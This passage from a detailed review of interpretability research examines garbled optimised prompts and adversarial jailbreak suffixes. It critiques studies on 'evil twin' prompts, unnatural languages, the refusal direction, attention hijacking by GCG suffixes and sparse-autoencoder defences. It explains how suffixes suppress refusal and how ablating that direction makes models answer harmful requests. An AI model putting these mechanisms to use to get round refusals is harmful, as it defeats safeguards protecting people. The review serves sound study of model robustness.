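The first half of this formula depends only on the original prompt, so it is the same for every candidate p. Suppose it equals −22 and the answers have an average log probability of −27 after one candidate and −30 after another. The estimated divergences are then 5 and 8. The first candidate's divergence would be 3 lower whatever the value of the first half, so the search only needs to make the second sum as large as possible.

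The second sum is the logarithm of P(d₁ | p) × … × P(dₙ | p), the probability of drawing exactly these answers after p, which statisticians call the likelihood. Minimising the estimated divergence is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation, with the prompt as the unknown. This also means that the search needs only the answers, not the original prompt.

With natural logarithms, the star string's divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the string. For GPT-4's paraphrase, the divergence of 16.3 makes it about 12 million times less probable. These factors are large because the differences accumulate over a whole answer. If the answers were 100 tokens long, each token would on average be about 4 per cent less probable after the string and 15 per cent less probable after the paraphrase.

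The divergence compares the wording of answers as well as their content. A paraphrase with the same meaning can still have a high divergence if the model starts its answer differently or uses another format. The garbled string's low divergence therefore does not mean that the model interpreted it more accurately than the paraphrase.

### What the evil twins contain

Melamed and colleagues ran the search on 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection for tuning chat models, using 100 answers to each from Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 read the answers and suggested prompts that could have produced them. Some searches started from arbitrary tokens and others from one of GPT-4's suggestions. The table shows how often each search came closer to the original prompt than the alternative did, counting ties as half a win.

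| Search | Closer than GPT-4's suggestion | Closer than the plain search from a GPT-4 suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| From arbitrary tokens | 54% | 10% |
| From a GPT-4 suggestion | 92% | – |
| From a GPT-4 suggestion, with a fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| From a GPT-4 suggestion, English tokens only | 94% | 56% |

The search's results depended heavily on its starting point. From arbitrary tokens, it did hardly better than GPT-4's guesses. One instruction asked for the meaning of the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God". GPT-4's guess quoted the saying in full and scored 1.2 (lower is better). The search that started from this guess returned it unchanged, so this "evil twin" is a readable question. The search from arbitrary tokens ended at 36.8, probably because it could not assemble the quotation one token at a time.

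Many of the garbled strings also contain long readable stretches. One string that imitates a request to create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform includes the words "data model for a driver on a car", which also appear in GPT-4's suggestion. The string scored 1.6 and the suggestion scored 15.9.

Some of the apparent noise may also be meaningful. For the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4's paraphrase, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4, while the string "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" scored 3.7. "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the string appears to keep the number that the paraphrase left out. Another string, which imitates a request for an opinion on the problems of using AI, contains "problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI". "Которы" is the Russian word for "which" without its last letter, "vil" is Danish for "will" and "zou"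 is Dutch for "would".

Melamed and colleagues mention a similar idea from research on image generators. One generator produced pictures of birds from the phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and the philosopher Raphaël Millière pointed out that the phrase resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the names of two bird families.

If the model treats "két" as a number, the token reflects a data feature, since the model must have learned the word from Hungarian text. Readers who know only English would mistake it for noise. But the vocabulary contains pieces of so many languages that some apparent matches will be coincidences. An experimenter could test whether this match is a coincidence by replacing "két" with "három", the Hungarian for "three", and counting the methods in the answer.

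Even if the foreign fragments carry meaning, the search does not need them. Melamed and colleagues limited the search to tokens that occurred in a sample of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The resulting strings had fewer strange characters and matched the original prompts about as well as before. So a foreign word in an optimised string can be both informative and a search artefact, because the algorithm could have used an English token for the same purpose.

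Penalising improbable prompts did not make them fluent either. With the penalty, the string for "How can cities become more eco-friendly?" was "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco GreeZcaptx". Larger penalties made the prompts more probable but moved them further from the original. All these searches used GCG, so the result may reflect the difficulty of finding fluent prompts by single-token swaps, as in the comparison of algorithms by Hu and colleagues.

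### Ratings on commercial models

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings made on Vicuna-7B to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 3, with 3 meaning a faithful answer to the original, readable prompt.

Gemini Pro received the top rating for 75 of the 100 strings, Vicuna-7B for 71, GPT-4 for 62, Claude 3 Sonnet for 54 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. These ratings suggest that the models were using something any capable model can read, because strings that relied mainly on peculiarities of Vicuna should have worked best on Vicuna.

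The readable words left in the strings are an obvious possible explanation for why they transfer between models. All 100 strings came from searches that started from a GPT-4 suggestion, and most models will give a sensible answer to a string that still contains "data model for a driver on a car". The ratings therefore show that the strings transfer, but not that their unreadable parts do. To test the unreadable parts, an experimenter could rate strings from searches with arbitrary starting points, or delete everything except the English words and rate what remains. The Pythia strings described earlier came from arbitrary starting points, but Melamed and colleagues tested them only on other Pythia models.

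The ratings also measure something different from the divergence, because a response can faithfully answer the original prompt in words that Vicuna would never have used. The strings could therefore lose much of their precision on another model and still receive the top rating.

### Two replacement tests that seem to disagree

Melamed and colleagues tested whether a few readable words account for an optimised string's effect, in which case replacing the other tokens should make little difference. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with the "unknown" token, a placeholder for text outside the vocabulary, and measured how far the model's answers moved from those it gave to the intact string. They then repeated the test on the original prompts. The replacements generally changed the model's answers more for the optimised strings, especially on Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2.

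Rakotonirina and colleagues, by contrast, found harmless substitutes for most of the tokens in their strings. But they tried 10,000 replacements for each token, while Melamed and colleagues tried one. Each token had 303 harmless substitutes on average, so a replacement drawn at random from the 10,000 would leave the continuation unchanged only about 3 per cent of the time. Most tokens can therefore have a harmless substitute even though nearly every substitution changes the continuation.

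The tests also define damage differently. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the model still chose the same continuation, which it can do even if that continuation's probability falls considerably. The divergence, by contrast, measures every shift in probability. The placeholder may also cause trouble itself, because a token that stands for unknown text is probably rare in training.

Neither difference explains why the same placeholder disrupted natural prompts less, but grammar may. In "Describe the … formation process", the surrounding words limit what could fill the gap, while a garbled string offers few such clues. If so, the strange tokens contribute to the output, but the test does not show whether they contribute meaning or merely complete a fragile combination of tokens.

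Sensitivity to word order varied by model. On Pythia, shuffling the tokens changed the answers to the original prompts more than the answers to the optimised strings in nearly all pairs. On Mistral, the optimised strings were more sensitive in about three quarters of pairs, and on Vicuna there was no clear difference. The Pythia result differs from that of Rakotonirina and colleagues, who found that shuffling ruined both kinds of prompt on that model, although their measure required close agreement with one continuation.

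### Strings that a model can translate back

Duan and colleagues designed their search so that the string had to carry information. They took a readable sentence S and looked for a string x from which a model could recover it, choosing x to maximise

log P₁(S | x, t) + log P₂(S | x, t),

where t is a request to turn x into natural language, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities under Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. Their full objective can also sum over several such requests.

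The search starts by shuffling the words of S and inserting exclamation marks. At each step, both models propose single swaps, as in GCG. The models have different vocabularies, so the algorithm converts these proposals to ordinary text, then keeps the one with the best total score.

This objective is much more demanding than asking for a particular style or topic. If S states a fact about a company that does not exist, the models cannot recall it, so the string has to supply it. Duan and colleagues found that the models recovered the exact original wording from 56 per cent of the strings for one set of sentences and 66 per cent for another.

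They then tested whether models could answer ordinary English questions about the garbled texts. One set of 100 texts contained invented facts, such as "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". The other contained 100 easy arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The search started from the shuffled texts in the table.

| Average accuracy | Facts, original | Facts, shuffled | Facts, garbled | Arithmetic, original | Arithmetic, shuffled | Arithmetic, garbled |
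|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Five other models | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The five other models, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, retained 82 per cent of their original accuracy on the facts and 62 per cent on the arithmetic. The strings are therefore unlikely to be a glitch in the two models used for the search. The other models did better on garbled arithmetic than the search models, probably because some of them are much larger and better at arithmetic.

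The two base models that solved about half as many garbled problems as readable ones were first given eight worked examples. With only one example, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the garbled problems fell from 38 to 23 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 42 to 33 per cent. The examples contained no garbled text, so the models could not have learned to read it from them.

### The words left over from the original

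One of the arithmetic texts reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its garbled version includes "absolutely 7 do): shortly . seastar collected the" and several pieces of computer code, but it also contains all twelve distinct words and numbers from the original. Someone who knew the question was about the total number of arms could probably work out the answer from the garbled version.

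The garbled version of the sentence about EcoGardens also keeps "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative". It replaces "a new … packaging" with "um nouvelles packstoff", which combines Portuguese for "a", French for "new" and German for "packaging material". As with "két", part of the apparent noise may be translation. For the invented facts, Duan and colleagues scored answers by looking for keywords, so a name surviving in the string can be enough to answer a question such as which company launched the initiative.

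An unreadable string can also contain words in altered form. Language models can reconstruct words whose letters are out of order, according to *Word Form Matters* (2025). Counting only exact matches would therefore underestimate how many of the original words a model can recognise.

Performance dropped sharply when Duan and colleagues barred the original words. This may be because those words carried most of the information, but barring them also deprived the search of a good starting point, and GCG often does badly without one. Better strings without the original words might exist, as Duan and colleagues suspect.

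Leftover words are not a complete explanation. The shuffled texts contain every original word, yet accuracy on the five other models was 0.54 for facts and 0.27 for arithmetic, compared with 0.80 and 0.54 after the search. The search must have added something useful, perhaps a better word order, punctuation that separates phrases, or tokens that convey relations between the words.

A simple control could distinguish between these possibilities. An experimenter could delete every token in the garbled string that has no counterpart in the original text and leave the remaining words in the same order. If accuracy did not change, the search would have helped mainly by improving the word order. If accuracy fell to the level of the shuffled texts, the strange tokens would explain the improvement.

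In a different control on the arithmetic texts, Duan and colleagues kept only the most influential 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the tokens in each readable problem, with or without random tokens to fill the gaps. The four models tested never exceeded 28 per cent accuracy on these altered problems, but reached 41 to 75 per cent on the garbled strings. The researchers take this as evidence that the strings preserve a structure the models rely on.

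But the shortened problems often lacked necessary information. Cut to 70 per cent of its tokens, the problem about Carly became "Carly collected7 starfish5 arms each and one seastar arms." The number 14 is missing, so nobody could calculate the total, but the garbled version kept all three numbers. A fair comparison would give both versions the same facts.

Duan and colleagues also give the original words a central role in their own account of how models read the strings. They deleted each token in turn and measured the change in the model's final activations. Deleting tokens that also appeared in the readable text tended to change the activations more than deleting other tokens. In some examples, the model's intermediate layers seemed to put words back into a more natural order. The activations for a garbled text also became more like those for its readable version as the model read the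 question.

They conclude that models filter out noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. This account is plausible and does not require patterns that people cannot see. With the noise removed, one of their strings reads "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", which is odd English but easy to understand.

Claims that a string is unreadable should also be tested on people, since text that looks hopeless at first can still be decipherable. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) gives human readers and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same multiple-choice questions about ordinary text and about text written with readability deliberately sacrificed, using a mixture of languages, symbols and abbreviations. Running the same test on Duan and colleagues' strings would show how much of the strings' content readers cannot understand.

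### Training on garbled instructions

The title *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* alludes to the dispute about image classifiers. Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can learn from their unreadable strings. They used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and first had GPT-4 shorten the instructions because many were too long for the search. They then trained base models on garbled versions of the instructions, paired with the original answers in plain English.

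Other copies of the models received the readable instructions, the same number of random tokens, or no instruction. The table gives average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

| Base model | Readable instructions | Garbled instructions | No instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
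| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

Training with garbled instructions worked almost as well as training with readable ones for all three models. It beat training with no instructions by about 12 percentage points for Llama-3-70B, but by 3 points or less for the other two. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did better after training with no instructions (0.579) or random tokens (0.563) than with garbled instructions (0.552). Its overall advantage from garbled instructions came from questions that required a written answer.

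In the AlpacaEval test, a judge model compares two models' answers to the same requests, and a score of 50 per cent means they are equally good. Models trained on garbled instructions won 49.78, 47.13 and 52.22 per cent of comparisons with counterparts trained on readable ones. The average is 49.71 per cent, which matches the figure in the paper's abstract but not the 48.82 in its results section. Both figures are close to 50, so the discrepancy does not affect the argument.

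Near-equality is less impressive because the instructions are not the main thing a model learns from, as Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained two base models on the LIMA answers with each instruction left blank. These models won 43.3 and 43.7 per cent of comparisons with models trained on complete pairs. Without this training, the base models won only 2.4 and 4.7 per cent.

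Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the answers gave the instructions away by repeating them. They estimated that slightly less than 10 per cent of the LIMA answers begin by rephrasing the instruction. After they removed most of this rephrasing and repeated the experiment on one of the models, the model won 43.3 per cent of comparisons, almost the same as before.

A better explanation is that the models had already learned in pretraining which answers belong to which instructions. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to an instruction's own answer and to a good answer to a different instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4 per cent of the time, and the tuned version 77.4 per cent. But the base model gave still higher probability to text that was not an answer at all. Training on answers corrects this, whatever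 text precedes them.

Training on unsuitable answers can still improve a model somewhat. Llama-2-7B won 22.9 per cent of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7 per cent after training only on mathematics problems. Training on chess games gave no such benefit, with a win rate of 2.1 per cent. Hewitt and colleagues also wrote three simple rules by hand, which gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, the base model won 24.4 per cent of comparisons without any further training.

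Because of this work, Duan and colleagues included the control with no instructions, which is the right baseline. Their garbled instructions beat it on all three models' MixEval averages, so the strings contributed something to the training. But leftover words could account for the contribution, since a garbled instruction that still mentions a recipe or a poem links the request to its answer. Duan and colleagues did not check this by training on the shuffled instructions with random insertions, which they used only to test reading.

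Their other training experiment tested whether models could learn to read the strings better. They garbled 1,333 arithmetic problems for training and 654 for testing, and paired each training problem with several correct solutions to make 14,886 examples. The four models solved an average of 31.8 per cent of the garbled test problems after training on garbled problems with their solutions, 20.6 per cent after training on readable problems, 14.5 per cent when the problems were left out of the training examples, and 11.9 per cent when random tokens replaced them.

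The gain of 11.2 points shows that the strings have something in common that a model can learn, which Duan and colleagues describe as generalisable "unnatural patterns". However, all the strings came from the same search and share its by-products, such as stray code, exclamation marks and words out of order. A model could learn to ignore these and look for the numbers, but that pattern would not necessarily appear in ordinary text. Testing the trained models on strings from a different algorithm would show how far the skill extends.

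If the strange tokens carried patterns from ordinary text, we would expect training on them to help with ordinary text. Duan and colleagues report that models trained on the garbled arithmetic problems did not match those trained on the readable ones. They suspect the problems were too long for the search to garble well. This is possible, but the result does not support the claim that garbled and readable problems are interchangeable for training.

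This evidence is much weaker than that from the relabelling experiment on images, because Duan and colleagues started from pretrained models, left readable words in the instructions and kept the correct answers. A model could improve in all their tests without learning anything from the unreadable tokens. Their experiments show that garbled instructions do little harm to training, but not that the unreadable tokens contain useful features.

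### Suffixes that impose a style

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) make a different claim about features in *Unleashing the Unseen*, which studies suffixes and the style of the answers they produce. They collected harmless requests with answers in a single style, either poems or numbered points, and derived a suffix to represent each style. They added these suffixes to 500 other harmless requests. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, between 74 and 89 per cent of the answers had the intended style, according to a manual check.

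The suffixes for numbered points also made both models less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the data they came from contained nothing harmful. The suffix for poems reduced refusals on Mistral but had no measurable effect on refusals on Llama 2. A pattern drawn from harmless data can therefore act like an adversarial suffix, depending on the pattern and the model.

Zhao and colleagues also took suffixes made to overcome refusals and added them to harmless requests. Some gave the responses a recognisable style. One made the model present its tips for staying healthy as a BASIC program. That suffix consisted of raw vectors rather than tokens, but they report similar effects from some token suffixes.

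These results use "feature" in another sense, to mean a consistent property of the model's answers. The model surely learned the style from its training text, since it must have seen many poems and numbered lists. But the suffix need not resemble anything that accompanies poems or lists in that text. The search selected tokens for producing the style, so its success shows only that such tokens exist. Those tokens may have ordinary associations with the style, or they may produce it through a connection found nowhere in the corpus.

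Another weakness of the reverse case is that no suffix could count against the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues admit that some of their suffixes produced no observable style, and suggest that these may have had no feature or one that people failed to recognise. A suffix that seems to have no style could therefore still fit the hypothesis. A fairer test would fix a list of styles in advance, have raters judge the answers without knowing which suffix produced them, and include random suffixes for comparison.

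## What the strings do inside the model

A suffix that makes a model write poems may activate the same internal features as a plain request for a poem, or it may produce the poem through a different internal process. The tokens and the answer look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the activations in between to tell which occurred.

### Different activations behind the same answers

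In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni tested how two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, complete facts such as the continent a place belongs to. They compared handwritten prompts with five-token strings from AutoPrompt and with sets of five raw vectors. One AutoPrompt string, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", worked better than "belongs to the continent of". Across all the tasks, the larger model answered correctly 46.1 per cent of the time with the AutoPrompt strings, compared with 28.8 per cent with the handwritten prompts.

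The researchers recorded which units each prompt activated in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each position separately. The overlap in activated units, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and from 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Handwritten prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60 in the larger model. The correlation was only 0.13 when handwritten prompts were compared with AutoPrompt strings.

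Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni selected the units typical of one kind of prompt and listed the words in Wikipedia that activated them most. The units typical of handwritten prompts responded to words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". In the smaller model, those typical of AutoPrompt strings responded largely to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". The researchers tentatively concluded that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit.

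This conclusion rests on very few units. Only four in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt strings, although looser criteria gave similar results. In the larger model, the four also responded to many ordinary words, and the overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher. Optimised strings often contain pieces of code, so units that respond to code should respond to them too, even if the model has no special pathway for unnatural text. Comparing the AutoPrompt strings with random tokens or real code would test this, but the study compared them only with handwritten prompts and raw vectors.

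A test on untrained models is also weak evidence for any one explanation. AutoPrompt failed almost completely on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, so the strings depend on training. But an untrained model hasn't learned anything about continents, so AutoPrompt would be expected to fail under every explanation.

The activations clearly differ, and Melamed and colleagues used probes and found a similar difference in other models. But two prompts can activate mostly different units and still affect the output through the same few features. A more specific test starts with an internal feature whose effect on the output is already known.

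### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified such a feature in chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. For a given layer and position, the candidate direction is

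r = (1/128) Σ h(harmful request) − (1/128) Σ h(harmless request),

where h is the vector of activations and each sum runs over one set of requests. Every layer and position gives its own candidate. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that affected refusals most while changing other behaviour little.

Arditi and colleagues then tested whether the direction r causes refusals. When they removed the component along r from the activations, 13 open chat models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added r, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Only the activations changed in these tests, so the direction has a causal role in refusal. They note, however, that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name.

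The cosine similarity, (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖), measures how closely an activation vector h points along r. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If r is (2, 0), the vector (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and (3, 12) has one of about 0.24, although both have a component of 3 along r. A lower cosine can therefore mean that the component along r has shrunk or that other components have grown.

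### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues used this measure to study an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The cosine similarity at the last token before the answer was high for the requests alone and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

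Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction, r, on harmful requests contributed much less with the adversarial suffix. This measurement uses only the component along r, so growth in other components cannot explain the fall. The heads normally attended to the request, but with the adversarial suffix their attention shifted to the suffix. Random suffixes shifted it less.

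The random suffixes rule out the explanation that any ten or twenty tokens would have had the same effect. However, Arditi and colleagues studied only one adversarial suffix on one model, as they acknowledge. They tested it on 128 requests, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular request, but it may not hold for other suffixes. This suffix also worked on many requests, which may make it unusual. Without a failed optimised suffix to compare, we cannot tell whether the suppression occurs only with successful suffixes or with any string from such a search.

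The experiment also doesn't show that the suppression was necessary. An experimenter could test that by adding the direction back with the suffix in place and seeing whether the refusals returned. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a direction they had identified with harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues note that this contrasts with their own result. Both findings could be right if a model can still represent a request as harmful when a suffix has stopped it from refusing.

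### Why an internal effect does not reveal its source

A model calculates its next-token probabilities from its activations, so any string that changes the output must change the activations that control it. If a model refuses because of the direction r, a string that prevents the refusal will usually have to weaken r or interfere with its later effects. We would therefore expect a successful suffix to suppress r whatever makes the suffix work, so the suppression doesn't by itself show that the suffix contains a meaningful pattern that people overlook.

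Suppose three suffixes each lower the component along r by 4. The first works through a data feature, a phrase that often preceded helpful answers in the tuning data and that accounts for the whole reduction. The second works through the model's internal geometry. It has ten tokens that each lower the component by 0.4 because their features overlap slightly with r, and no training text ever combined them. The third works through untrained behaviour, because it contains an under-trained token whose embedding happens to have the right effect. Measuring the change along r therefore can't distinguish the three mechanisms.

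Researchers can answer narrower questions by comparing successful optimised strings with other strings. Random strings show whether gibberish in general has the effect, and natural text shows whether any added words do. Failed optimised strings show whether the effect is tied to success or is a common by-product of the search. These comparisons don't show how a token acquired its effect on r.

An experimenter could put the influential tokens into ordinary sentences and check whether they still lower r. If they do, the next step would be to count how often they precede helpful answers in the tuning data. If they lower r only alongside the suffix's other tokens, the model is less likely to have learned an association with any single token.

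### How a suffix reaches the answer

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied a much larger sample that included many failures. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request, and combined each with 741 requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. A suffix's universality is the share of the 741 requests on which it succeeded. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2 per cent, and the strongest on between 20 and 60 per cent. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the most important tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 suffixes for each.

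To find the route from suffix to answer, researchers took 1,000 successful prompts and prevented certain later tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all of the prompts failed when the template tokens could not attend to it. Blocking other routes only occasionally made a prompt fail.

Part of this result follows from the model's design. The first token of the answer depends on the activations at the last template token, and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Information from the suffix must therefore pass through the template tokens to influence the start of the answer. If the experimenter blocks that path, the model begins its answer as though the suffix were absent.

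In control runs, Ben-Tov and colleagues fixed the opening of the answer, using either meaningless characters or agreeable words. Blocking the route to the template tokens still caused failures. With a fully agreeable opening, blocking it turned more than 60 per cent of successes into failures for most suffixes. The suffix must therefore do more than supply the first few words, even though the search rewarded only an agreeable opening.

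In another experiment, the researchers paired 300 failed prompts with successful ones that contained the same request. They copied the output of the attention heads at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and in most cases the failed prompt then succeeded. The first token of the answer had to match the successful run's, because the template tokens are the same in both runs and copying the attention output at every layer reproduces their activations. But later tokens can also attend to the failed prompt, so the full answer could still have become a refusal. The success in most cases shows that a few token positions account for most of the effect.

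### Measuring attention dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. In each layer, this output Y is a sum of vectors, one for each earlier token. Each vector is a transformed version of that token's activations, multiplied by the attention it receives. The dominance of a group of tokens T is

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²,

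where Y_T is the part of the sum that comes from T. The dominance scores of all the groups add up to 1.

If the suffix contributes (4, 1), the request (−1, 1) and the template (1, 0), then Y is (4, 2) and ‖Y‖² is 20. The dominance is 18/20, or 0.9, for the suffix, 0.2 for the template and −0.1 for the request. The request's dominance is negative because its contribution points partly against the total.

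The comparison used 30 harmful requests and six kinds of suffix: random characters or words, irrelevant natural text, formatting instructions, demands for a harmless opening, handwritten attempts to overcome refusal, and 100 GCG suffixes. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had on average more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, and the request contributed much less than usual. All the suffixes were in the same position, so position alone cannot explain the difference.

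These controls support the conclusion that high dominance is typical of GCG suffixes and unusual in random, natural and handwritten ones, which Arditi and colleagues could not establish from a single suffix. High dominance is apparently not the only way to overcome a refusal, because handwritten prompts can do so with less dominance. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* also suggests that different methods succeed through different internal features. It analysed 10,800 attempts using 35 methods and found that probes could distinguish successful prompts from failed ones very accurately, but did poorly on methods absent from their training data.

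### Dominance and universality

More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over a set of requests. In layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, the rank correlation between this average and universality was 0.55 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The correlation was strongest in layers 18 to 21 and absent in the first and last layers. The researchers compared layers using 10 of the 30 requests and found similar values on the other 20, so the result is unlikely to come from picking the best of many layers.

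Universal suffixes succeed more often by definition, and success might itself change the attention pattern. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the prompts that the model refused. The more universal suffixes still had higher dominance. This is their most useful control because it shows that the suffixes differ inside the model even when the outcome is the same.

A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and it does not show that dominance causes universality. To test the role of strong attention more directly, Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention and reduced the top 1 per cent to a tenth of their size. They did this for every prompt, without marking which tokens belonged to a suffix.

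| Model | Successful suffix prompts, before and after | Accuracy on MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, which suggests that the intervention did not simply damage the models. A small number of strong attention links therefore causes much of the suffixes' success. The experiment doesn't explain universality, however, because it measured how often prompts succeeded, not how widely each suffix generalised.

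Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes but not what it contributes. Ben-Tov and colleagues mostly leave the link to features such as the refusal direction to future work, but they found similar correlations when they measured the contribution along a direction that separates successful GCG prompts from failed ones. Attention weights alone also gave similar results, so the suffixes apparently gain influence at least partly because the template tokens attend to them strongly.

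It is still unclear why the suffixes attract so much attention. In conversations used for tuning, the last part of a user's message may often contain the most important instruction, and a model could learn to attend to certain cues there. The suffixes would then be exploiting a feature of the training data. They could also attract attention through combinations of activations that no ordinary message produces. Both accounts predict high dominance, so Ben-Tov and colleagues' results don't favour either.

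### Bugs, features and steering

*Between the Bars* describes optimised strings as "bugs" that induce "features" because it found that they are far outside the distribution of normal text, even compared with strings of similar meaning, and that they change the model's activations in a structured way.

According to a reader's notes on *Between the Bars*, the paper compared optimised suffixes with baselines made by replacing each token in a suffix with the token whose embedding was closest. The model predicted the next token much less confidently after optimised suffixes than after the baselines. When an algorithm sorted the activations into two groups without labels showing which prompts were optimised, the groups largely matched the two kinds of prompt.

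If the notes are accurate, the baselines are a better control than ordinary prose, because they are also odd sequences of tokens. The comparison suggests that optimised strings differ from other gibberish in more than their readability. But a string that works has to change the activations behind the answer, so a difference from the baseline activations isn't surprising. A baseline of optimised strings that failed would show whether the grouping depends on success.

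This evidence also isn't enough to justify the word "bug". The counting argument implies that a search with no reward for fluency will nearly always return an improbable string, even if the string works through a learned association.

*Between the Bars* reports that the strings are similar in meaning to the outputs they induce. Readable keywords could explain this similarity, since Cherepanova and Zou found that optimised prompts share some tokens with their targets. If so, part of the supposed bug is an ordinary connection between words and topics. Deleting every token related to the output and repeating the comparison would show whether the rest of the string is still similar in meaning to the output.

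The evidence that the strings induce "features" is stronger. *Between the Bars* reports that understanding the activations made it possible to steer models, both towards harmful answers without a suffix and towards resisting suffixes. According to the reader's notes, the steering used the difference between the average activations after optimised and baseline suffixes. If this difference changes behaviour without a suffix, it has a causal effect on the output and isn't just a sign that the text is unusual.

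This supports a feature inside the model, but not the claim that the string contains a feature of the training data. The average difference between prompts that overcome a refusal and prompts that do not should contain something related to refusal, however the successful prompts work. The paper's description therefore fits the evidence best if "feature" means something in the model's activations and "bug" means only "very unusual text".

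### Sparse autoencoders

Averages such as the refusal direction isolate one effect at a time, while a sparse autoencoder covers many. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable topics or types of text.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* compares lists of the most active features and reports an overlap of 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. The overlap is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If the lists are the same length, two suffixes shared just over half their features, and a suffix and random text shared about a sixth.

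Random text is a weak control because the suffixes all came from searches with similar goals and may contain similar punctuation and code. Comparing the successful suffixes with failed ones, or with shuffled copies of the successful ones, would show how much of the overlap depends on the adversarial effect.

The same study also replaced the activations in one layer of a model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which keeps the most active features and discards the rest. This mainly tested a defence, but it also gives evidence about what the suffixes depend on. Suffixes made on the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B succeeded on it 77.3 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they succeeded when an autoencoder reconstructed layer 20.

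| Average number of active features | Success of the suffixes |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

If a suffix worked only through the few strongest features, we would expect it to still work after the reconstruction. The results are consistent with it also needing many small effects, as the geometric explanation predicts. But optimised strings are fragile, and any disturbance might stop them working. Testing random noise of the same size as the reconstruction error would help to separate these two explanations. The reconstruction can also change behaviour by itself. With an autoencoder in layer 5, the model complied with 12.2 per cent of harmful requests that had no suffix.

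Another weakness of autoencoder features as evidence is that a search can manipulate them. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts GCG to change which features a text activates, including how highly a chosen feature ranks, sometimes with only small changes to the text. A search could therefore find a string that activates a feature associated with poetry but isn't poetic.

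### Tracing circuits

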